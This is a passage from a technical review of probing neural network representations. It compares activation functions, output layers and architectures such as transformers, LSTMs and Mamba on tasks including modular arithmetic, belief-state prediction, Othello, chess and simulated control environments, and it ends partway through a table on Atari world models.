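Alleman and colleagues then gradually moved the clusters towards an exclusive-or arrangement, in which clusters with the same label are at opposite corners of a square. In the full exclusive-or, A + B − C − D is zero, so tanh neurons have no shared direction to align with. Target alignment, parallelism and cross-condition accuracy were low for both activation functions. Once a flat boundary could separate the clusters even slightly, the tanh networks largely discarded the input arrangement. In the ReLU networks, target alignment rose gradually as the labels became more separable.

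Noise in the training inputs has a similar effect. As the noise increased, the tanh networks switched abruptly to preserving the arrangement of the inputs, much as ReLU networks do. The switch took more noise when the labels were more separable. The ReLU networks changed less, and moderate noise made their representations somewhat more like the labels.

The difference between tanh and ReLU also appeared on tasks with 8 or 32 clusters and several labels, and in the last layer of networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers. For image tests, Alleman and colleagues grouped the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and STL-10 into five pairs and trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. The difference was in the same direction, though its size varied.

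### Consequences for unneeded variables

If this carries over to models of an environment, a state variable that the task does not need should be easier to read from a ReLU network than from a tanh network. A high probe score for such a variable would then reflect the activation function more than the training objective. But Alleman and colleagues tested only classifiers. The untrained splits also remained readable even with tanh, so the difference may be small.

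Later theory suggests that the difference may also depend on how the network was trained. Wang and colleagues analysed the optimal solutions under weight decay for inputs that are uncorrelated or already partly arranged by label. In every such solution for a ReLU network, the parallelism score is 1 and all training inputs with the same labels share a single hidden state, so a probe on those inputs could read only the labels. Very wide tanh networks have the same property. When Wang and colleagues trained ReLU networks by gradient descent on uncorrelated inputs, the parallelism score also approached 1.

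Yang and colleagues followed the parallelism score during training, for two binary variables in very wide networks. They use the ratio ν of the variance along the exclusive-or to the variance along the variable itself. The score is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

In a linear network, the final score depends on the geometric mean of the ratio for the inputs (νx) and the ratio for the targets (νy):

α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

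If the labels have no noise, νy is 0 and the score ends at 1 regardless of the inputs. Networks with erf, an S-shaped function close to tanh, approximately follow the same rule. With ReLU and noise-free labels, the score reaches 1 only if νx is at most 1. The formula gives a score of about −0.08 at νx = 4, and the score approaches −1 as νx grows further.

Uncorrelated inputs have a νx of exactly 1, so this agrees with Wang and colleagues. It also makes the ReLU result of Alleman and colleagues somewhat surprising, since their four random clusters were nearly uncorrelated. Input noise, shorter training or the lack of weight decay might explain that result. A researcher who expects ReLU to preserve an unneeded variable should therefore report the weight decay and probe several checkpoints, because the variable may fade late in training.

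### Before or after the activation function

Yang and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, applying erf or leaky ReLU cannot raise a positive parallelism score.

When the input is two independent variables, each +1 or −1, the parallelism score is 1 and a linear probe cannot read their exclusive-or. A very wide random ReLU layer without biases lowers the score to 0.47 but makes the exclusive-or perfectly readable. A tanh layer without biases leaves the score at 1 and the exclusive-or unreadable. Probes that have to transfer to new conditions therefore tend to work better before a ReLU, while probes for combinations of variables tend to work better after it.

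To test the idea in trained transformers, Yang and colleagues replaced GELU with the identity function in the MLP just before the point where they read the residual stream. In the vision model DINOv3, parallelism for an object's shape rose or stayed the same at every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, it rose for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

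Their theorem does not cover GELU, and removing GELU from a trained model differs from training without it. Neither this experiment nor Alleman and colleagues' experiments on deeper networks compare transformers trained with different activation functions, so they leave untested how that choice affects probes for a latent world state in transformers.

### Adding numbers modulo 97

Oddness may also explain an exception in a study of modular arithmetic. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons to add two numbers modulo 97, so that 90 + 10 gives 3. Swaroop trained three networks with each of five activation functions (ReLU, GELU, SiLU, tanh and a quadratic function). For every function, average accuracy was at least 99.4% on pairs held out of training.

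In most active neurons, the input weights form a wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. With ReLU, the waves are nearly square. If A and B are the positions of the two numbers on their waves, a neuron receives roughly cos A + cos B, while the answer depends on A + B. The output weights also form a wave. For four of the activation functions, its phase (how far the wave is shifted) matches the sum of the two input phases, with a correlation above 0.999 when inactive neurons in the quadratic networks are excluded. For tanh, the correlation was 0.05, but it rose to 0.97 when Swaroop ignored shifts of half a wave.

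Swaroop leaves the tanh case open. A likely explanation is that moving both input waves by half a period reverses the sign of cos A + cos B but leaves cos(A + B) unchanged. The output of a tanh neuron without an offset also reverses sign, so on average it contributes nothing to cos(A + B), just as it contributes nothing to z². An offset fixes this, but tanh bends downwards above zero and upwards below it, so neurons with opposite offsets would need output waves half a period apart, which matches the data.

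Swaroop also replaced the learned weights with ideal waves and set all biases to zero. Accuracy fell to 0.8% for tanh, about the level of guessing, but stayed at 99.5% or higher for the other four activation functions. The study shows that an activation function can change how a network computes its answer. Because it examined weights and fitted no probes, it doesn't show whether a probe would read the intermediate steps better or worse.

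### Separability under ReLU, GELU and SiLU

An activation function can make two classes easier or harder to separate with a flat boundary. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, give conditions under which ReLU, GELU and SiLU are certain to help. They consider every flat boundary that keeps all examples of a target class on one side, and choose the one that admits the fewest examples of other classes. The score is

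s = 1 − (intruders admitted) / (size of the target class)

With 40 target examples and 16 unavoidable intruders, s is 0.6. Complete separation gives 1.

A linear map that loses no information leaves s unchanged, so any change must come from the activation function. Each of the three functions keeps its output within known bounds for a given input, so we can use the values before activation to calculate limits on how far each example can move along a chosen direction. If an intruder ends up beyond every target example even in the worst case within these limits, the activation function is certain to exclude it. If the examples that were already outside also stay outside, s rises by at least the number of these intruders divided by the size of the target class.

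Wei and colleagues checked this in 18,360 small experiments that all started at s = 0.6 and varied the scale and shift of the inputs. In 8,202 of them, the conditions guaranteed that all earlier exclusions would survive, and the actual gain in s was never below the guaranteed gain. At one setting, GELU and SiLU each raised s by 0.375 on average, just above the guaranteed 0.3725. In many other cases, the actual gain was much larger than the guaranteed one.

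These conditions concern fixed sets of points and do not rank the three functions. What a probe can read also depends on the scale and shift of the values entering the activation function, which biases and normalisation layers both affect. GELU can therefore make different information readable in different networks.

### Single neurons and decodability

Activation functions also affect whether single neurons match single variables, a property easily confused with decodability. In the solutions that Wang and colleagues derived, each active ReLU neuron responds to one value of one label, while tanh neurons generally respond to mixtures of labels, but the parallelism score is 1 in both cases. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that the activation function influences single-neuron tuning and population geometry in trained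 recurrent networks.

van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, found an even sharper contrast between neurons. In their linear networks, every neuron responded to every class with varying strength. In sigmoidal networks, large groups of neurons shared the same combination of classes. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a few neurons each responded to one class and the rest carried almost no information about the task. Yet the inner products between hidden states were similar in all three. They obtained these results with an unusual form of regularisation that depends on the size of the dataset, so ordinary training may not produce such clean patterns.

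An unpenalised linear probe is indifferent to these patterns. If R is a rotation, replacing h with Rh and the probe's weights w with Rw gives

(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

Rotating the hidden state and a linear probe's weights together leaves the probe's predictions and R² unchanged. For example, let a and b be independent variables with equal variance, each stored in its own neuron. Rotating the hidden state by 45 degrees changes the two neurons' values to (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. A linear probe on either neuron alone now predicts a with an R² of 0.5, but a probe on both still reaches 1.

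A ridge penalty does not change this, because a rotation preserves the length of w. Standardising each coordinate before applying the penalty can change it, as can a penalty that favours probes with few nonzero weights. The argument holds only for a rotation of the finished hidden state. Rotating the values before they enter a ReLU changes which neurons switch on, so the probe may read something else.

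## Output layers, attention and recurrence

Most of the networks described so far end with a linear layer that computes one weighted sum of the last hidden state for each possible output. The softmax function then turns these sums, called logits, into probabilities. Because the output layer can use only weighted sums, the network may have to store information in a form that weighted sums can recover. If so, linear probes would succeed because of the output layer, and their scores would be similar for networks as different as transformers and LSTMs.

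### What a linear output layer guarantees

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this idea into a theorem. They write the logits as W·h, where h is the final hidden state and the matrix W has one row per token. A feature f, such as which country a text is about, is "communicable" if several contexts share the same value of it and if some fixed list of weights φ recovers it from the logits:

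φ·(Wh) = g(f)

for every context, where g assigns a number to each value of the feature. The theorem states that such a feature occupies the same subspace of the hidden state in every context. To prove this, Saurez and colleagues rewrite the left side as w·h, with w = Wᵀφ. Two contexts with the same value of f must have the same w·h, so their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Everything that this readout can use about f lies along w.

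The theorem's weakness is that its definition assumes f is linearly readable, since the condition φ·(Wh) = g(f) already means that a linear probe with weights w reads f perfectly. The same proof would work for raw pixels or an untrained network if f were linearly readable there. The theorem explains why one direction works in all contexts once a feature is linearly readable, but not why the feature is linearly readable.

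If a network with a linear output layer predicts the next token well, a linear probe on its final hidden state can read the approximate log-odds between any two next tokens. This is because the network's logits are close to the logarithms of the correct probabilities, apart from a constant that all tokens share, and the difference between two logits is a weighted sum of the final hidden state. Other variables are linearly readable only if they are close to linear functions of these log-odds, or if the network stores them linearly for some other reason. Othello-GPT has a linear output layer and almost always picks a legal move, yet linear probes on it can barely distinguish black discs from white ones.

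A linear probe can predict a probability from its log-odds alone with little error. The R² is 0.993 if the probability is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.91 if it is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Saurez and colleagues assume that the output layer acts directly on the residual stream, and list GPT-2 and Llama as models that satisfy this assumption. But both models normalise the stream before the output layer. The guarantee therefore applies to the normalised state, while a probe on the raw stream reads the log-odds multiplied by a factor that can change from input to input.

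The argument is weaker still for earlier layers. Saurez and colleagues extend it to the part of attention that copies information between positions, which is also a linear map. But the positions attention copies from depend on a product of two vectors, and an MLP applies an activation function. A network could store a variable in a form that only these nonlinear steps can use, as Saurez and colleagues acknowledge for the step that selects positions.

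They also claim that a word supplies the direction for its own feature, so the hidden state for "France" can serve as a ready-made probe for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With the best attention head, this method sorted descriptions of animals into six classes with 84% accuracy in Llama 3 8B but only 25% in GPT-2 Small (chance is 17%). Both models have the linear connections that the theorem requires, so these connections cannot explain the difference. GPT-2 Small may have learned less about animals, since only 35% of its own answers were right.

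### Dividing modulo 97

Saurez and colleagues tested the role of the output layer by replacing that layer with an MLP in a two-layer transformer and training the network to divide modulo 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49 modulo 97, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

A network can solve this task with a circular code. Every nonzero remainder modulo 97 is a power of 5, so dividing two numbers means subtracting their exponents, and the exponents start again after 96 steps. If the network arranges the numbers around a circle in order of their exponents, division becomes rotation. A linear layer can read the result. If the answer is at angle θ, the logit for a candidate at angle θₖ can be

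cos(θ − θₖ) = cos θ · cos θₖ + sin θ · sin θₖ

This is largest for the correct candidate, and it is a weighted sum of the two coordinates cos θ and sin θ.

With the MLP as its output layer, the transformer reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems. Saurez and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the same hidden states, without letting it influence the network. The probe's accuracy was about 20%, far above the 1% expected from guessing but far below the network's accuracy. In this run, the network's representations of the numbers did not form a circle. With other random seeds, the network learned a circular code, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

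The experiment shows that a network can answer correctly even when a linear probe mostly fails to read the answer. This could not have happened with a linear output layer, because the layer's own weights would have been a linear probe with 95% accuracy. The MLP also ends in a linear layer, so a probe on the neurons just before that layer would be as accurate as the network. Changing the output layer therefore only moved the point where the answer is guaranteed to be linearly readable.

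This result matters less for latent world states because the probe in this experiment targeted the network's output, while a probe for an Othello board or a pendulum's velocity targets a variable that the network was not trained to output. A linear output layer does not guarantee that such a variable is readable at any layer.

### The rival explanation from training

In 2024, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (not the Jiang who wrote *Refit the Probe*) proposed another explanation, that linear codes come from the next-token objective together with the implicit bias of gradient descent. This bias means that, among the many weight settings that fit the data equally well, gradient descent reaches some kinds more often than others. Saurez and colleagues say that their theory complements this one, because architecture limits the forms a code can take and training selects among them.

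The modular division runs partly support both accounts. Some runs learned a circle even though the MLP output layer did not require one, so training can favour a linearly readable code. Other runs with the same architecture and objective did not learn one, so gradient descent does not guarantee such a code. Comparing the proportion of runs that learn the circle with each kind of output layer would show how much each factor contributes.

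Training has to be part of any explanation, because a network's architecture is the same before and after training. Shai and colleagues' transformer had linear connections from the start, but the error of their belief-state probe fell steadily as the network learned.

### The same beliefs in four architectures

If the architecture below the output layer mattered a great deal, transformers and recurrent networks should store beliefs differently. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) compared a transformer with three recurrent networks: an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a plain recurrent network with tanh neurons. Each had four layers with 64 coordinates per layer. The researchers trained all four networks to predict the next symbol, joined each network's hidden states from all layers into one vector,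 and looked for a single linear map plus a constant from that vector to the correct belief.

One of the four training processes was Mess3. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate the other three, but a more general kind of model can. It uses a short vector that follows the same update rule as a belief state but whose entries are not probabilities. For example, repeated measurements of a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, can generate the process called Bloch Walk, whose beliefs are points in a disc instead of a triangle. The training data are ordinary strings of symbols, and the networks run on ordinary computers.

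Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of beliefs decoded from the transformer and the LSTM with the angles between the correct beliefs. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 on Mess3, Bloch Walk and a process called Moon. When they tried to decode the beliefs of a model that remembers only the last three symbols, the R² was 0.36 to 0.56 on Bloch Walk and Moon. The GRU and the plain recurrent network also gave good fits, with much smaller errors than untrained networks. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* (2026) reports the same finding for all four architectures, probably from the same experiments.

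Riechers and colleagues conclude that the geometry of beliefs is universal across architectures. But all four networks share a linear output layer, and for most of these processes that layer nearly settles the matter. In Bloch Walk, the belief has two coordinates, b₁ and b₂, and the probabilities of the four symbols are

0.25 ± 0.069·b₁ and 0.25 ± 0.069·b₂

The belief is therefore a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities. These probabilities stay between 0.18 and 0.32, a range narrow enough that their logarithms are almost linear in the belief too. Any network that predicts Bloch Walk well through a linear output layer must represent the belief almost linearly, regardless of how it computes the belief.

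| Process | Symbols | Free coordinates in the belief | Do next-symbol probabilities determine the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Bloch Walk | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Moon | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| FRDN | 2 | 3 | No |

The FRDN process is a better test. It has only two symbols, so the prediction for the next symbol is a single number, while the belief has three free coordinates. All four architectures fitted the FRDN beliefs better than untrained networks did, and the output layer cannot explain this improvement. The evidence is limited because Riechers and colleagues trained each combination of architecture and process with one random seed and on sequences of only eight symbols.

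The exclusive-or process of Shai and colleagues is a similar test, since many of its beliefs give the same prediction for the next bit. They explain that the final layer alone was not enough because the last layers can merge beliefs that require the same output, leaving the difference only in earlier layers. They also mention a hand-built transformer, which shows that a network can predict well without a linear code for beliefs. If trained networks of several designs still use one, training is the more likely reason.

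### How attention builds a belief

Two architectures can compute the same beliefs through different intermediate steps. A recurrent network can apply Bayes' rule one symbol at a time, because it carries its state from each step to the next. A single attention layer receives all the symbols at once and has to combine them in a weighted sum.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a sum can achieve. They trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and proposed that attention computes

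r = π + Σₛ [P(current state | symbol at position s) − π]

where π is the belief before seeing anything, one third for each state. Each past symbol contributes a correction as if it were the only symbol seen, and attention adds up the corrections.

In one of their versions, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the current state's letter with probability 0.6 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.2. A letter's influence is multiplied by 0.55 at every step. The table compares the formula with the exact belief.

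| Letters seen | Exact belief in A, B, C | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| A, B | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| A, A | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| A, A, A | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 |
| A repeated indefinitely | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

The sum is exact for one letter and close for two, but it becomes overconfident when the same letter keeps appearing. An ideal observer who already expects state A learns less from another A, but each correction in the sum does not depend on the other letters.

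Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the trained transformers. The attention weights shrank with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which letters appeared. After attention, the hidden states formed a fractal that matched the formula and differed from the fractal of correct beliefs. The MLP then transformed the first fractal into the second. The match was closest when each state emitted its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

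A probe placed between attention and the MLP would therefore read a distorted version of the belief. Piotrowski and colleagues compared plots and did not fit probes, so they did not measure how much this would lower the probe's score. In the example above, the drop would probably be small for short sequences. But a researcher who compared this point in a transformer with the output of a recurrent layer would be testing the transformer before its MLP had finished the computation.

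The number of attention heads also matters. If the process moves to each of the other states with a probability above one third, the influence of a letter changes sign at every step. For instance, if the process never stays in the same state, seeing an A makes state A less likely at the next step and more likely at the one after. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce this alternation. Transformers with one head captured the beliefs incompletely and predicted less well. With a second head, which wrote its corrections in the opposite direction, the final hidden states closely matched the correct beliefs.

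### At which layer a variable becomes readable

Deeper networks have more places to do this work, and researchers often treat a plot of probe accuracy by layer as characteristic of the architecture. Jiang compared these plots for five architectures on three tasks: parity, the running product of permutations of three items, and the nesting depth of brackets. Each network had four layers with 128 coordinates. The table gives the average and standard deviation, over four seeds, of probe accuracy at the most informative layer for each task. Accuracy is rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

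| Architecture | Parity, third layer | Permutations, third layer | Bracket depth, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.66 ± 0.29 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| Mamba | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.56 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.09 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.43 ± 0.08 | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |
| LSTM | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| GRU | 0.82 ± 0.36 | 0.84 ± 0.32 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |

By the last layer, every average for parity and permutations was above 0.9. For bracket depth, every architecture was almost perfect from the second layer onwards.

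According to Jiang, Mamba and the recurrent networks become readable only at the end on parity and permutations, while the transformer builds up its code gradually, but on bracket depth the transformer is readable at once and the others take longer. The averages only partly support this. The transformer leads on bracket depth, though the GRU is close behind. On permutations, the transformer is behind Mamba and almost level with Mamba-2. Its lead over Mamba on parity is uncertain, because the four transformers' scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.95.

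The task makes a larger and more consistent difference. At the first layer, the transformer scored 0.11 on parity and 0.99 on bracket depth, and the LSTM scored 0.10 and 0.73. Bracket depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so it is a linear function of the counts. Jiang found that the transformer's first attention layer spreads its weight fairly evenly over the earlier brackets, which produces roughly the average needed to compute depth. Parity is the exclusive-or of the bits so far, which no weighted sum can express.

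One GRU computed parity perfectly in its first layer, while the other three scored between 0.21 and 0.25 in theirs. A single GRU layer can therefore do the whole task. Parity became readable later in the other three because of the solutions they learned in training, not because of a limit of the architecture.

The pattern was clearer in two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, after Jiang fine-tuned them on the tasks. When the models counted open brackets in Python code, probe accuracy came within one percentage point of its best by 55% of the way through Pythia's layers and by 83% of the way through Mamba's.

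### Changing the target instead of the architecture

Jiang's strongest evidence against a fixed signature comes from changing only the prediction target. One group of networks learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and another learned to predict the nesting depth of the same strings. Jiang then probed both groups for bracket type, using test cases in which neither the symbol counts nor the last few symbols indicated the type. Guessing would be right half the time.

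| Architecture | Trained on bracket type, third layer | Trained on depth, third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96.1% | 54.3% |
| Mamba | 80.4% | 50.3% |

The type of the innermost open bracket was readable in one network and almost absent from the other, although both had the same architecture and inputs. In carry-through, by contrast, input tokens stay readable even when the network doesn't need them. The bracket type is harder to preserve because a network has to work out which bracket is still open.

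The contrast disappeared in models with 1.4 billion parameters. Jiang probed a Pythia model and a Mamba model when each first reached a fixed task accuracy and again at the end of training, and the scores were 84% to 87% on both architectures. In an earlier comparison, a probe had scored near chance on one Pythia run and 81% on one Mamba run, but that gap came from training progress, since the two runs had reached different accuracies on their tasks.

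Jiang also tried to turn the pattern into a rule by recording predictions, for three new tasks, of whether the variable would become readable early or late. A prediction counted as correct only if it held for both the transformer and Mamba, and none of the three did. In four-layer networks that mixed attention blocks with Mamba-like blocks, readability at the third layer depended on the type of the top block, averaging 0.9995 for one type and 0.65 for the other. This result replicated with four new seeds but not in six-layer networks. Nobody yet has a rule that uses the architecture, the task or both to predict the layer where a variable becomes readable.

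Final-layer probes can also miss differences in the methods that networks have learned. Probes read parity almost perfectly from all five architectures on 40-bit strings, the length used in training. On 120-bit strings, the LSTM still gave the right answer every time, while Mamba was 77% accurate and the transformer 67%.

### Seven transformers on Othello

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral, Qwen2.5, BART, T5 and Flan-T5. All seven are transformers, so the study does not cover recurrent networks. The last three have a separate encoder for the input, while the others use a single stack of layers. After training on the full set of 23.8 million synthetic games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time.

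Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of probing for the board. They took the final hidden states of two models at the same points in the same games and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. The cosine similarity between the matched states ranged from 69% to 97% across the seven pairs they report.

They present this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but two models could have similar hidden states because both encode the move number and the latest moves, with no board in either. Comparing each model with an untrained copy would help rule this out. The models in this comparison were also trained on only 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their top moves on synthetic games were illegal.

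The scores also depend heavily on the method. For BART and T5 on championship games, the similarity was 69% when the mapping was learned from matched pairs of states and 85% when it was learned without them, even though the first method uses more information. Differences of 10 or 15 points between pairs of models may therefore mean little. Fitting mine/yours probes to all seven models would test directly whether they encode the same board.

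### Training networks to output a chess board

Another approach is to train each architecture to report the world state directly, without a probe. Walker and Lyons (2026) do this in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* with 10 million human chess games. After every move, a network must output 75 labels covering the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant captures and the move counters. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

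Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. All three update a running state by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the latest move. The kind of matrix determines what they can track. For example, a model can track parity by multiplying a number by −1 for every 1 in the string and leaving it unchanged for every 0. A design that can only multiply each coordinate by a positive number cannot do this. Walker and Lyons chose versions that allow richer updates, such as negative multipliers or mixing within small blocks of coordinates.

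The recurrent networks did much better than the transformer at about 3 million parameters (one layer) and 8 million parameters (two layers). Having so few layers probably put the transformer at a disadvantage, because a single attention layer has to combine the whole game in one step, while a recurrent layer can update its representation of the board after every move. From about 18 million parameters and four layers, most of the networks were close to maximum accuracy on human games.

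Human games repeat familiar openings and arrangements of pieces, so a network can often identify the right board without tracking every move. The architectures still differed at the largest size, about 43 million parameters, on games of random legal moves cut to the same lengths as the human games. Recurrent networks with simpler updates generally did worse on these games as well.

These results show what an architecture can learn when it is trained to output the exact board. Walker and Lyons did not probe any networks trained only to predict moves, so the results do not show what such networks store. The benchmark is still useful for interpreting probes. If an architecture cannot output the board accurately even after being trained to, a low probe score on a move-predicting network of the same design and size would not be surprising. Random games would also make a harder test set for probes,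 since architectures that perform equally well on human games may differ on random ones.

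## Probing world models that predict simulated environments

World models for robots and video games usually use images to predict how an environment will change after an action. A simulator that produces these images also supplies the exact position and velocity of every object, so researchers can label each hidden state without error.

### Three models and three tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright by turning its pivot, and in CartPole by pushing the cart that carries the pole. In Reacher, it moves the tip of a two-link arm to a target. They trained each model on each task using either the simulator's true state, including velocities, or images, with four random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 networks.

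| | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to reconstruct its input | Yes | No | No |
| Learns to predict reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of information about motion | A recurrent state | Three images, encoded together | Three images, encoded separately |
| Image size | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 224 × 224 |
| Training data | Up to 1 million steps of its own experience | Up to 1 million steps of its own experience | 200,000 recorded steps |

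The models also choose actions differently. *VIGOR* (2026), which adapts one training method to both DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, notes that DreamerV3 learns a policy from imagined sequences, while TD-MPC2 plans ahead with its model. Any of these differences could cause a gap between their probe scores.

### Position is easier to read than velocity

For the main results, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a small MLP to predict each state variable and reported its error as a percentage of their shuffled-target control's error. Position errors were mostly between 0% and 7% and differed little between networks trained on states and those trained on images. Velocity errors were generally between 3% and 22%, and were clearly higher for networks trained on images.

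These figures do not show that velocity is linearly decodable. LeWorldModel encodes each image separately, but the MLP received three successive hidden states and could compute velocity by comparing positions across them. The study also has no untrained control. A network trained on true states receives velocity as an input, so a probe might be able to read it even if the network's weights were random.

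Zhang and colleagues fitted linear velocity probes to the released LeWorldModel networks, but the probes failed even on the joined encodings of two or three successive frames. A linear probe could read position well, but subtracting its estimates may not recover velocity, because an R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of 22% of the position's standard deviation, which may be larger than the movement between two frames. The environments also made the task harder. In PushT, heavy damping stops objects almost at once, and in Reacher, random torques change the velocity too quickly to be tracked from the frames.

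However, linear probes can sometimes recover some information about velocity. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to pairs of LeWorldModel states from a robot arm that moves cubes. The predictions for the gripper's velocity had a correlation of 0.44 with the true values, which corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.19.

### Latent rollout consistency

A model may encode the present state well and still predict the next one badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore call a world model faithful only if it meets two conditions. The next hidden state it predicts must match the one it gets by encoding the environment's actual next state, and different environment states must have different hidden states.

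They test the first condition with latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of an episode and then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions alone, without new observations. LRC compares this prediction, ẑ(H), with the hidden state z(H) that the encoder computes from the real observations:

LRC(H) = R²(z(H), ẑ(H))

The R² is an average over coordinates, weighted by their variance.

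LRC must be paired with a probe, because a hidden state can be predictable without being informative. For example, a hidden state that contained only the latest actions would have a perfect LRC, since the model receives those actions as input. LRC also measures each model in its own coordinates. To check that this was fair, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded the predicted hidden states into physical variables and scored those instead. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.81.

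TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 often earned high rewards despite a low LRC. To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate reward and choose actions, and planned with its predicted hidden states alone. Networks trained on true states still scored about 900 out of 1,000 on the two swing-up tasks. Those trained on images scored about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole, so the removed parts had been compensating for poor predictions.

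### Three constructed failures

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also built three artificial world models for CartPole, using the simulator in place of a trained network. They added increasing amounts of noise to either the predictions or the encoder, and let a planner choose actions with each model.

| Hidden state | Where the noise enters | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² | LRC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
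| True state | Predictions | 1 | 1 | Falls | Falls |
| True state after invertible mixing | Predictions | Low even without noise | 1 | Falls | Falls |
| Estimate of the true state | Encoder | High | High | Collapses | Can stay high |

In the first case, both probes are perfect because they read only the current hidden state, while the errors are in the predictions.

The second case uses the invertible nonlinear mixing described earlier, which loses no information. Without noise, the planner has an exact model of CartPole, yet a linear probe recovers the state poorly. A low score on a linear probe therefore does not rule out a perfect world model.

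In the third case, a small error in the starting state grows over a long prediction, so LRC collapses. The reward can still remain high, probably because the planner encodes a new observation before every decision, so errors have little time to build up.

The mixing also made learning harder for real networks. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained LeWorldModel on mixed states, it solved CartPole with zero or one mixing layers, but not with two or three. The MLP's position error rose from about 0.5% with one layer to more than 1.5% with two. The input contained the same information each time, so the difference must come from the coordinates used to represent it.

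### Giving the networks the velocity

If a lack of velocity information limits networks trained on images, supplying it should improve their predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained all three models on CartPole images with the true velocities of the cart and pole added to the image encoding. During testing, each model received the velocities only at the start and had to predict everything after that.

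| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Images and velocity | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | One image | 27.7% | 130.6% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images and velocity | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
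| LeWorldModel | One image | 79.4% | 130.4% |
| LeWorldModel | Three images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| LeWorldModel | Three images and velocity | 99.6% | 1.3% |

Supplying the velocity greatly improved TD-MPC2's predictions and closed most of the small remaining gap for LeWorldModel. Missing velocity therefore explains part of the difference between images and true states.

For TD-MPC2, using three images instead of one cut the velocity error from 131% to 11%, but LRC barely changed. A probe whose score looks respectable may therefore still be too inaccurate for prediction.

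DreamerV3's predictions got worse. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the model could use the supplied velocity when updating its state from an observation but not when predicting ahead. The velocity error also hardly fell, so this result is weak evidence about whether a better encoding of velocity would help DreamerV3.

Better predictions did not increase LeWorldModel's reward much. With three images, giving it the velocity raised its reward from 151 to 178, compared with 757 for the version trained on true states. Swinging the pole up takes longer than the 30 steps over which LeWorldModel's predictions had improved.

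### IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang probed two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong, IRIS and DIAMOND, using true positions and scores from the game's memory. IRIS converts each image into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and predicts future tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND removes noise with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages to a small bottleneck and then enlarges it, with shortcuts between stages of equal size.

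The table gives the R² for Breakout, using each model's best layer.

| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
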